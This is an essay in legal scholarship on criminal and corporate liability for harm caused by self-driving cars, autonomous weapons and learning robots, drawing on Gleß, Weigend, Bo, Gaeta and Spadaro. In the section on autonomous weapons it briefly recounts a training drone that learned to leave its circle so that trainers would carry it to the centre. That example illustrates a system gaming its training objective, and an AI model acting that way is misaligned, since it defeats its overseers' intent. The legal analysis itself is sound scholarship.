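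Gleß and Weigend thought in 2014 that this was already plausible for search engines and online shops, which people keep using even though they know these services may misuse their data. Self-driving cars were still exceptional, so anyone who put them on the road created an exceptional risk. Once driverless trains and cars became a familiar part of traffic, operators would be liable only for avoidable faults in design or programming. The 2016 article adds avoidable faults in operation.

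Reasoning about search engines is harder to apply to cars, because a cyclist cannot choose which cars come to the junction the way an online shopper can choose another shop. A product's risks can become familiar simply because companies sell a lot of it, so familiarity is weak evidence that the people exposed to those risks have accepted them.

### The compromise

Gless and colleagues propose relaxing the duty of care now, before self-driving cars have become normal, in proportion to the social benefit of the machine. A manufacturer may get more latitude with a self-driving car than with a toy. Gleß and Weigend give the example of a car that, in rare tests, stopped abruptly when it met an unforeseen situation. After sufficient testing, the manufacturer might still be allowed to sell it.

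The duties to test, monitor and react to reports remain strict. If a new car has isolated malfunctions that nobody can explain, the manufacturer must look for the cause. Gless and colleagues say the manufacturer must withdraw the car if neither misuse nor outside interference explains the incidents and reprogramming does not fix them. This is severe and hard to reconcile with their tolerance for rare mistakes, because a learning machine's rare mistakes may well be impossible to explain. The 2014 version is easier to apply. It requires the manufacturer to stop selling the car if the harmful behaviour goes beyond very rare situations or gross misuse.

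An operator who meets these duties is not guilty, and the injured cyclist counts as the victim of a risk that society has accepted. The cyclist may still receive money from an insurer or under civil rules that require no fault. Gless and colleagues prefer to limit the operator's criminal liability by adjusting the duty of care rather than by treating the risk as a justification, because it would be hard to explain to someone hit by an out-of-control car that the injury was justified.

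Judges could work out the details under a general clause that allows for "development risk". Gleß and Weigend prefer to set the permitted risks in statutes or regulations, separately for different machines and uses, although this takes more work. Operators would then know the rules in advance, and a democratic process would decide how much danger the public has to accept.

Gless and colleagues find United States law broadly similar, but with differences that matter to manufacturers. They discuss a South Korean woman whose robot vacuum cleaner sucked up her hair while she slept on the floor. To win damages in an American court, she would have to prove a defect in the design, manufacture or warnings. Criminal negligence would require a gross deviation from reasonable care, which is more than German law demands. Over thirty states recognise some duties after a sale, but these vary. Courts have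 repeatedly refused to make manufacturers update their products, which could be an important gap for cars that depend on software.

### Who pays for progress

Under the compromise, random victims bear some of the harm that comes with progress. The cyclist may never have wanted a self-driving car and may gain nothing from it. Bijan Fateh-Moghadam, a legal scholar at Basel, explains in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht* (2019) how civil law can make the people who profit pay for this harm. If they must pay regardless of fault, they have a reason to build the machines carefully and to consider how many they put into use.

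He opposes a criminal version of this rule. He argues that a person who sells a permitted product with due care has broken no norm that punishment could reaffirm. Beck doubts that money is enough because, in her view, a serious injury may shake people's trust in the law, and no payment or new regulation expresses disapproval as strongly as a conviction. She is right about cases in which someone was careless. But if everyone was careful, there is nobody to disapprove of, and a conviction would mislead the victim about what happened.

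"Social benefit" is also a vague standard for deciding whether someone has committed a crime. Gleß and Weigend list combat drones beside toys as machines of lower social value, but a defence ministry would rate the drones higher. Beck asks who benefits and whether the operator has used every available means of reducing the danger. She would allow less risk to bystanders than to people who have chosen to use the machine. She also warns against relying on companies' internal guidelines, which mainly serve the companies' interests. The preference for legislation partly answers this objection, because a parliament can at least weigh the interests in public, but it leaves courts with little guidance until the rules exist.

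Fateh-Moghadam doubts whether any special relaxation is necessary, because ordinary negligence law already distinguishes permitted from forbidden risks. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Tianyu Yuan, he lists typical mistakes that developers can recognise in advance, such as a badly chosen model, unsuitable training data or a poor safety evaluation. If the car missed the sign because its developers had trained it only on clean signs, a court could find them negligent without any new doctrine. He also compares a learning machine to an animal, which a Bavarian court described in 1987 as a source of danger because reason does not guide its behaviour. The person in control of such a danger must supervise it and may not simply trust it as one might trust a colleague.

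This is the most persuasive of the criticisms, though it applies more to how Gleß and Weigend describe their proposal than to the proposal itself. They write that criminal law lacks adequate tools for these cases, yet they build their solution from the existing tools and treat the exact doctrinal label as secondary. Fateh-Moghadam's approach leads to similar results in practice, since he would also acquit a manufacturer whose breach of duty cannot be linked to the injury. He rejects the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf's proposal to spare prosecutors from proving this link, pointing out that such proof is often difficult in cases against doctors too, and that nobody finds the resulting acquittals intolerable.

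Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, asks which risks programmers could understand and foresee, and which fall within their job. Her chapter, *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, appears in the same volume as Weigend's *Forms of Robot Liability*. A programmer may be responsible for a badly designed algorithm, but arguably could not foresee that someone else would label the training pictures wrongly. If a prankster puts stickers on a sign, liability depends on whether the programmer should have expected such an attack and guarded against it. Dirt on a sign is far more common than sabotage, so on Bo's approach it should be easier to hold the programmer responsible for failing to prepare for it.

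Bo admits that "programmer" is a simplification, since many people and firms help make a car. Her analysis still improves on the broad term "operator", because criminal courts convict particular people for their own failures.

### The fatal Uber crash

Blame can fall differently on each of these people. In March 2018, for example, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving technology killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was allegedly streaming a television programme. Bo reports that the National Transportation Safety Board found failings by both Vasquez and Uber. According to the Board, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian.

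Prosecutors ended the criminal investigation of Uber in March 2019 and later charged Vasquez over the death. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Bo sees the case as typical of a tendency to blame users before developers.

Under the tests in the 2014 article, the driver's failure would not be a defence for everyone else. Two people can be negligent in causing the same death, and the organisers of a road test should expect that a safety driver may be distracted. A German prosecutor would therefore also have to ask which engineers or managers decided how the software handled pedestrians and how the company supervised its drivers. Because of the plea, no trial examined whether any of them was criminally negligent.

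### Driverless cars on public roads

When Gless and colleagues wrote in 2016, both German and American rules still required a person on board who could take over. Germany dropped this requirement for some vehicles in July 2021, and its Road Traffic Act now allows cars to drive without a driver in approved areas. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the car off remotely and approve certain manoeuvres, but need not watch it all the time. The manufacturer must assess the risks and protect the car against hacking, and the car must store data about its operation. A 2022 regulation sets out the technical requirements and the approval procedure.

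This partly achieves what Gleß and Weigend wanted, since parliament has decided where such cars may drive and what duties each party has. But parliament has not specified how many accidents are acceptable, and it has created no exemption from the offence of negligent injury. A manufacturer could cite its approval as evidence of care, but that would hardly excuse ignoring later reports that its cars misread signs.

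The most experience with self-driving cars comes from the United States, where Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in several cities with nobody at the wheel. In 2025 its researchers published a study of 56.7 million miles, which found 82 percent fewer crashes that injured cyclists than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same places. The researchers work for the company, but their result supports the compromise's assumption that these cars can reduce the total harm.

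Some of the remaining accidents may still have been avoidable, and a court cannot tell from a low overall accident rate whether Waymo should have prevented a particular crash. In December 2025 the company announced a software recall after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The 2014 article keeps the manufacturer's duties strict for recurring, detectable faults of this kind. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and the federal road safety agency opened an investigation.

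The "normal risk" argument has therefore become stronger in some places than in others. Pedestrians in San Francisco meet driverless cars every day, while in 2025 most German projects were still trials with a safety driver on board. It would be odd if a manufacturer's criminal liability depended on how familiar local people were with its cars. The German approval system is a better basis, because it ties the permitted risk to a public decision about a vehicle and an area. Even in San Francisco, familiarity would excuse only mistakes that the company could not have avoided, which the relaxed duty of care already excuses.

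### The car as a witness

After an accident, the car's own data may be the best evidence of what happened. Gless and Weigend addressed such evidence in a 2021 paper, *Intelligente Agenten als Zeugen im Strafverfahren?* ("Intelligent Agents as Witnesses in Criminal Proceedings?"). According to the abstract, the paper explains how data generated by AI systems could enter a criminal trial and what difficulties this raises for the law of evidence. It also discusses whether an AI system could itself become a kind of witness, with other AI systems checking its reliability. The keywords include the right to confront witnesses and the privilege against self-incrimination. These could both matter in the case of the dirty sign, where a defendant may want to challenge the car's record of the sign and may object that their own car is supplying the evidence against them. A later Verfassungsblog article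 on the European Union's AI Act, *Das europaeische Versprechen fuer vertrauenswuerdige KI aus strafprozessualer Sicht*, links to the 2021 paper and notes that the Act makes exceptions for products already regulated elsewhere, such as cars. It argues that any AI system becomes a high risk to a fair trial once it generates evidence.

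## Autonomous weapons and corporate liability for robots

A car's data may show that it misread a sign without showing whether any person was at fault. In *Forms of Robot Liability*, Weigend gives two reasons to expect more such cases. Many people, often at different firms, help to make a machine, so it is hard to find the source of a malfunction, let alone someone to blame. Many machines also learn from experience, so nobody can predict exactly what they will do or fully explain it afterwards.

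Weigend illustrates the effect of learning with a drone whose trainers wanted it to stay inside a circle and head for the centre. Whenever it left the circle, they shut it off and carried it back in. The drone learned to leave the circle whenever it came near the edge, because someone would then take it where it was supposed to go.

The two causes raise different problems. When many people have worked on a machine, one of them may well have been careless, and the prosecutor only lacks proof of who it was. But when a machine has taught itself something harmful, everyone may have taken due care, in which case even a perfect investigation would find nobody to convict. Andreas Matthias drew attention to this second problem in 2004. According to Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Matthias thought society must either accept harm for which nobody is responsible or give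 up the machines and their benefits. Weigend looks for a solution between these two, and his answer for weapons differs from his answer for companies.

### When an autonomous weapon hits civilians

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. Loitering munitions are drones that circle an area looking for a target. Some already use learning software, and armies have deployed them in recent wars. An officer could launch one against tanks, and it could hit a bus full of civilians instead.

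Weigend (2023), in *Convicting Autonomous Weapons?*, considers who could be criminally responsible for unlawful harm of this kind. He rules out the weapon because it is not a conscious moral agent. For the people involved, he examines meaningful human control, individual criminal liability and command responsibility. According to the abstract, practical and doctrinal difficulties limit all three, especially the mental element that international criminal law requires. The article appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*, edited by Paola Gaeta and Marta Bo, in which other contributors examine the same difficulties in detail.

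The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. For future events, this means being virtually certain that they will occur, as the Court's Appeals Chamber held in 2014 and as Spadaro (2023) explains in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. The officer expected the munition to find tanks and so had no such certainty about the bus. A German court could at least consider negligent homicide, but negligence is not enough for the war crime of attacking civilians.

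The harder case is an officer who knows that the munition sometimes confuses buses with tanks and launches it anyway. German law counts this as intent if the officer accepts the possible harm, a state of mind known as *dolus eventualis*. Judges at the International Criminal Court read the Rome Statute the same way in the Lubanga decision of January 2007, which Weigend analysed in *Intent, mistake of law, and co-perpetration in the Lubanga Decision* (2008). But as Badar notes in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, the judges avoided the concept in their next major decision, in September 2008, and the standard of virtual certainty leaves little room for it.

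According to Gaeta, Bo thinks that either "intentionally" includes the most serious kinds of risk-taking, in which case the Court can punish most indiscriminate attacks, or most of them fall outside its statute. The Yugoslavia tribunal required less in its *Galić* judgment of 2003, where it was enough that the attacker should have been aware that the victims were civilians. The responsibility gap for weapons therefore results partly from how states and judges have defined the crime, and it would exist to some extent even if the munition had no learning software.

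Gaeta argues that the officer attacked the bus, even though the software chose the target, because the act required for the crime is launching the attack and the officer did that. In her view, the presence of civilians is a circumstance of the attack, and a malfunction does not change who attacked, just as it would not if an ordinary missile went astray. This fits Gleß and Weigend's view of cars, that a machine without a will cannot break the link between a person's conduct and the harm. Gaeta also agrees with Weigend that the weapon is not an offender and that the main obstacle to liability is the user's state of mind.

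### Human control and command

"Meaningful human control" is a popular phrase in the debate on regulating these weapons, but Spadaro finds that nobody has defined it clearly or used it consistently. The officer can still exercise some control over an autonomous munition by limiting the area, the time and the kind of target before launch, even if nobody steers it afterwards. Swarms are more difficult because their operators can change how individual drones respond to one another but cannot control the swarm as a whole.

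Bo tries to base liability on the control that people retain. According to Gaeta and Bo's *Introduction* to the special issue, her article deals with people who may commit a crime by omission when they fail to halt an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon. They can be liable in this way only if they are able to supervise the weapon and stop it, so she wants human control throughout the targeting process. In the case of the bus, the officer would have to see the munition turning toward it, realise the mistake and have time to call off the attack. The officer could not call it off if the weapon were built to work without a radio link.

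Bo is more optimistic about criminal liability than Weigend. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo 2025), a reply to the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, disputes that there will always be gaps in accountability for targeting mistakes. Bo would also extend her test for car programmers, whether they could understand and foresee the risk, to war crimes. She argues that weapons programmers partly decide how the weapon will apply the law of war, and that this control continues after delivery. Gaeta disagrees, because a war crime needs a link to an armed conflict and programmers usually work in peacetime, with no particular conflict in mind.

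Under command responsibility, a military superior can be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates that the superior should have known about. This standard is much lower than intent, so some scholars have proposed treating the weapon as the subordinate. Spadaro argues that this misunderstands the relationship. International courts ask whether the commander was able to prevent or punish crimes or report them to the authorities, and a commander cannot punish a weapon or report it for prosecution.

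Spadaro also points out that a superior is liable only if a subordinate has committed a crime. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who support extending this liability to weapons, think it is enough if the weapon has carried out the outward part of the crime, such as hitting civilians. They compare this to a soldier who has an excuse but whose commander remains liable. Spadaro replies that an excuse is an exception for someone who could normally be guilty, whereas a machine can never form the required intent. Treating the officer as the subordinate doesn't solve the problem either, because if the officer lacked intent, there was no war crime, and the officer's superior is not liable for failing to prevent one.

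But after the first mistaken attack, both of them are on notice. Spadaro argues that the superior must then prevent further crimes, if necessary by taking the weapon out of service until engineers have reprogrammed it. This resembles the duty of a car manufacturer that has received reports of missed signs. The comparison is of limited help to a prosecutor, who must still prove the officer's mental element for the second attack. One mistake makes another foreseeable, but hardly a virtual certainty. Unless the fault recurs regularly, the lower standard for superiors may never apply.

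Spadaro and Weigend both reject stretching command responsibility to fill the gap, but their remedies differ in emphasis. Spadaro wants one person to have enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible for its wrongs, so that superiors can then be held responsible in the ordinary way. Weigend would focus on strict duties in developing, testing and supervising the weapons, to prevent malfunctions and ensure they comply with the law of war.

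### What strict duties could achieve

An inspector can check compliance with duties of this kind before anyone dies, for example by finding out whether an army tested a munition on pictures of buses, and does not have to prove what an officer was thinking. A war crimes trial begins after the attack and, if the mental element is missing, ends in an acquittal from which the victims learn little.

Enforcement is the obvious weakness, because armies test weapons in secret and a state that wants a weapon quickly is a poor judge of its own tests. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Gaeta raises the possibility that this duty also binds the individuals who develop or acquire the weapon, so that a serious breach could make them criminally responsible, but she leaves the idea for others to explore.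 Such liability would attach a criminal penalty to the kind of duty Weigend has in mind, but it is also a form of the wider liability he advises against.

Victims may have a claim against the state even if no individual is guilty. Gaeta argues that an attack by a state's armed forces is an act of the state whatever weapon they use. She rejects Bérénice Boutin's argument that a fully autonomous weapon weakens the link to human conduct too much for its attack to count as an act of the state. The Protocol also makes a party to the conflict responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces and, where appropriate, liable to pay compensation. But another contributor, Abhimanyu Jain, thinks a state does not break the ban on attacking civilians if it makes an honest and reasonable mistake. Gaeta and Bo are not convinced, since the ban contains no such exception. If Jain is right, the attack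 on the bus could leave neither the officer nor the state responsible.

SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed that everyone agrees humans must remain responsible, but that the policy debate had paid little attention to how this would work in practice. According to Spadaro, states in the international talks had agreed by 2022 that autonomous weapons must stay within a human chain of command, but not on the form or degree of human control. In late 2023 they asked their expert group to draft elements of an international instrument in time for a review conference in 2026.

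### Weigend's doubts about punishing companies

Weigend had written about corporate criminal responsibility long before he applied it to robots. In *Societas delinquere non potest?* (2008), named after the old maxim that a company cannot commit a crime, he considered two ways to justify holding companies criminally responsible. The law can transfer the fault of a company's officers to the company, or it can look for fault in the company's own organisation. He found neither fully convincing in theory. He also warned against legislating too quickly, because legislators would have to redefine a criminal act and might change the character of criminal law.

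He nevertheless helped to draft a reform. According to a conference flyer from the Universität zu Köln, *Auf dem Weg zu einem modernen Verbandsstrafrecht* (2018), he and three other professors formed a research group on corporate criminal law in August 2014. The group published a draft statute, the *Kölner Entwurf eines Verbandssanktionengesetzes* (Henssler, Hoven and colleagues, 2017). He and Elisa Hoven also studied how the United States handles corporate crime, in *Praxis und Probleme des Verbandsstrafrechts in den USA* (2018). The US Supreme Court accepted corporate criminal responsibility in 1909.

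Main features of the Cologne draft reappeared in a government bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Integrität in der Wirtschaft*, which Chancellor Angela Merkel sent to the Bundestag in October 2020. It lapsed in 2021 without a vote because the coalition parties disagreed. The next coalition promised to revise the rules on corporate sanctions but collapsed in November 2024 before doing so. Germany therefore still relies on administrative fines, which authorities can impose on a company if its leading managers committed offences or culpably failed to prevent offences by employees.

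In *Forms of Robot Liability*, Weigend still calls corporate criminal responsibility a product of "crime-preventive pragmatism". He doubts that a company can deserve moral blame and objects that transferring an employee's fault to it duplicates responsibility for one crime. Critics add that shareholders, creditors and staff bear the fine. Weigend thinks that no theory can resolve the conflict over corporate punishment, so each state has to decide as a matter of policy whether to use civil law, criminal law or something in between. He then assumes that a state has chosen criminal law and asks whether it should extend corporate criminal liability to harm caused by robots. Because his proposal depends on that assumption, a reader who shares his doubts of 2008 can accept the argument without supporting corporate punishment.

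### Why the company's organisation matters

The simplest approach would be to treat the robot as a tool of the employee who uses it. The company would then be liable for the employee's mistake under the ordinary rules. Weigend thinks this would cover few cases, because it may be impossible to tell how the harm happened, whether any employee was at fault, or whether the company could have prevented the mistake.

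A bolder approach would treat the robot as an employee and transfer its fault to the company. Weigend sees the attraction, since this would give the company a strong incentive to design and monitor its robots well. But a robot does not make blameworthy decisions, so it has no fault to transfer. The approach would work only if the harmful event alone were enough to make the company liable, and Weigend considers such absolute liability hard to reconcile with European ideas of criminal justice.

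He therefore turns to the company's own organisation. A company that uses robots without making sure they work properly is at fault for organising itself badly. Weigend compares the company to a dog owner, who cannot predict everything the dog will do but can train and supervise it. He finds the comparison most convincing when the robot had a recognisable tendency to cause harm. He also warns that if the law is too lenient about robots, firms might replace employees with machines to escape the liability they would have for people.

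At one point he goes further and says there is good reason to sanction a company for using a robot when it cannot predict that the robot will act safely. Taken literally, this would cover every learning machine and contradict the tolerance for rare mistakes that he, Gless and Silverman defended in 2016, but the limits he adds later in the chapter show that he means something narrower. He worries that strict liability would deter companies from developing useful robots, and mentions insurance as an alternative to punishment.

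Weigend's limits on corporate liability draw on the American legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who defines control over an algorithm as the power to design it, shut it down, modify it or override its decisions. Diamantis thinks it would be unfair to punish every company that has any of these powers, so he also requires that the company benefit from what the algorithm does. A data centre, for example, might be able to shut down a delivery firm's software without benefiting from the deliveries. Weigend adopts both conditions and also requires fault. The company must at least have been negligent in programming, testing or supervising the robot, and the prosecutor must show that proper diligence could have avoided the harm.

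Weigend thinks that even countries that require fault by managers could adopt this model, because supervising robots is important enough to be a task for management. Germany would still need a new statute, since its existing fines depend on an offence by a human being and a malfunction does not count as one.

### One car and several companies

Weigend tests the model on an automated car that causes harm. The firm that designed the car, the manufacturer, the company that programmed the software, the seller and a corporate owner could all be liable. If a programmer recklessly installed defective software, the programmer's employer is liable under the ordinary rules. The special rule for robots applies only when nobody can trace the malfunction to a particular human source, for example because even experts cannot explain it, several causes came together, or the car learned by itself to do something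 harmful that nobody could foresee.

He then leaves open which company should be liable and says that legislation must settle the question. His own criteria of control and benefit weigh against holding the seller liable, since it profits from the sale but usually has no power over the car afterwards. A taxi company that owns the car can take it off the road and earns money from every trip, while the software company can modify the car's behaviour and may collect a fee for each mile. Both meet the criteria, so the criteria don't settle which is liable. A court would have to ask which of them neglected its own part of the supervision, and sometimes both may have.

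Michigan law, by contrast, has treated the automated driving system as the driver under traffic rules since 2016. The commentator Clint Westbrook infers that manufacturers should answer for crimes that result from faulty hardware or software in their cars. His approach is simpler for prosecutors, but it places the burden on the manufacturer even when a fleet owner may have neglected the car.

### How much of the gap remains

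Weigend's proposal requires negligence, yet it reserves the special rule for harm that cannot be traced to a particular human being. Both conditions can be met, although they appear contradictory. Suppose a taxi company lets its cars keep learning in traffic. The engineers assume that the safety department is checking what the cars have learned, and the safety department assumes that the engineers are. A car learns to roll past dirty "give way" signs and injures a cyclist. No single employee may have been careless enough to convict, but the company was plainly negligent because it never assigned anyone to check.

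Organisational fault reconciles the two requirements because the prosecutor must prove a failure in the company but need not name the person responsible. Weigend's wording obscures this, since he refers in one place to negligence by the company's "human agents" and in another to fault by the corporation. Swiss law already has a similar rule, under which a company can be liable if its poor organisation makes it impossible to attribute an offence to a particular person. But that rule still presupposes that someone committed an offence, so a separate rule is needed for robots.

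The model therefore deals well with the problem of many hands, at least inside one company. It is less effective with machines that learn. If the company monitored its cars properly and one still learned something nobody could have foreseen, the company was not negligent and is not liable. When even experts cannot explain a malfunction, it is also hard to prove that better supervision would have prevented it. A prosecutor could still succeed if the company had ignored earlier accidents, since taking the cars off the road would have prevented the next one whatever the cause.

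The remaining gap is mainly the first unexplained accident caused by a well-run company's machine. Weigend seems willing to accept this, which is consistent with his earlier view that the injured cyclist should rely on insurance when everyone has taken due care. In war, the first mistaken attack likewise goes unpunished because the officer has no warning of it.

### Whether weapons and companies call for different answers

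Weigend advises against widening criminal liability to close the gap for autonomous weapons, but a year later he defends wider liability for companies. Much of this difference is justified. A war crime conviction marks a person as one of the worst kinds of offender and can mean decades in prison, so there are good reasons to require intent. A company faces a fine, and many legal systems already punish negligence that causes death or injury. The International Criminal Court also has no jurisdiction over companies, so it could not apply his corporate model.

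With both autonomous weapons and corporate robots, Weigend attaches most importance to how people design, test and supervise a machine before anything goes wrong, so the contrast between the two settings is smaller than it looks. He allows a criminal penalty for companies that neglect these tasks, provided that the state already punishes companies.

The distinction is least convincing for arms manufacturers. A firm that sells a munition without testing whether it can tell a bus from a tank controls the design and profits from the sale, much like the maker of a carelessly designed self-driving car. The army's decision to launch the munition makes it harder to attribute the harm to the firm, but it does not excuse the firm's failure to test. Under a national law that followed the 2024 chapter, a prosecutor could have a case against the firm for negligent homicide even if the officer who launched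 the munition had committed no war crime.
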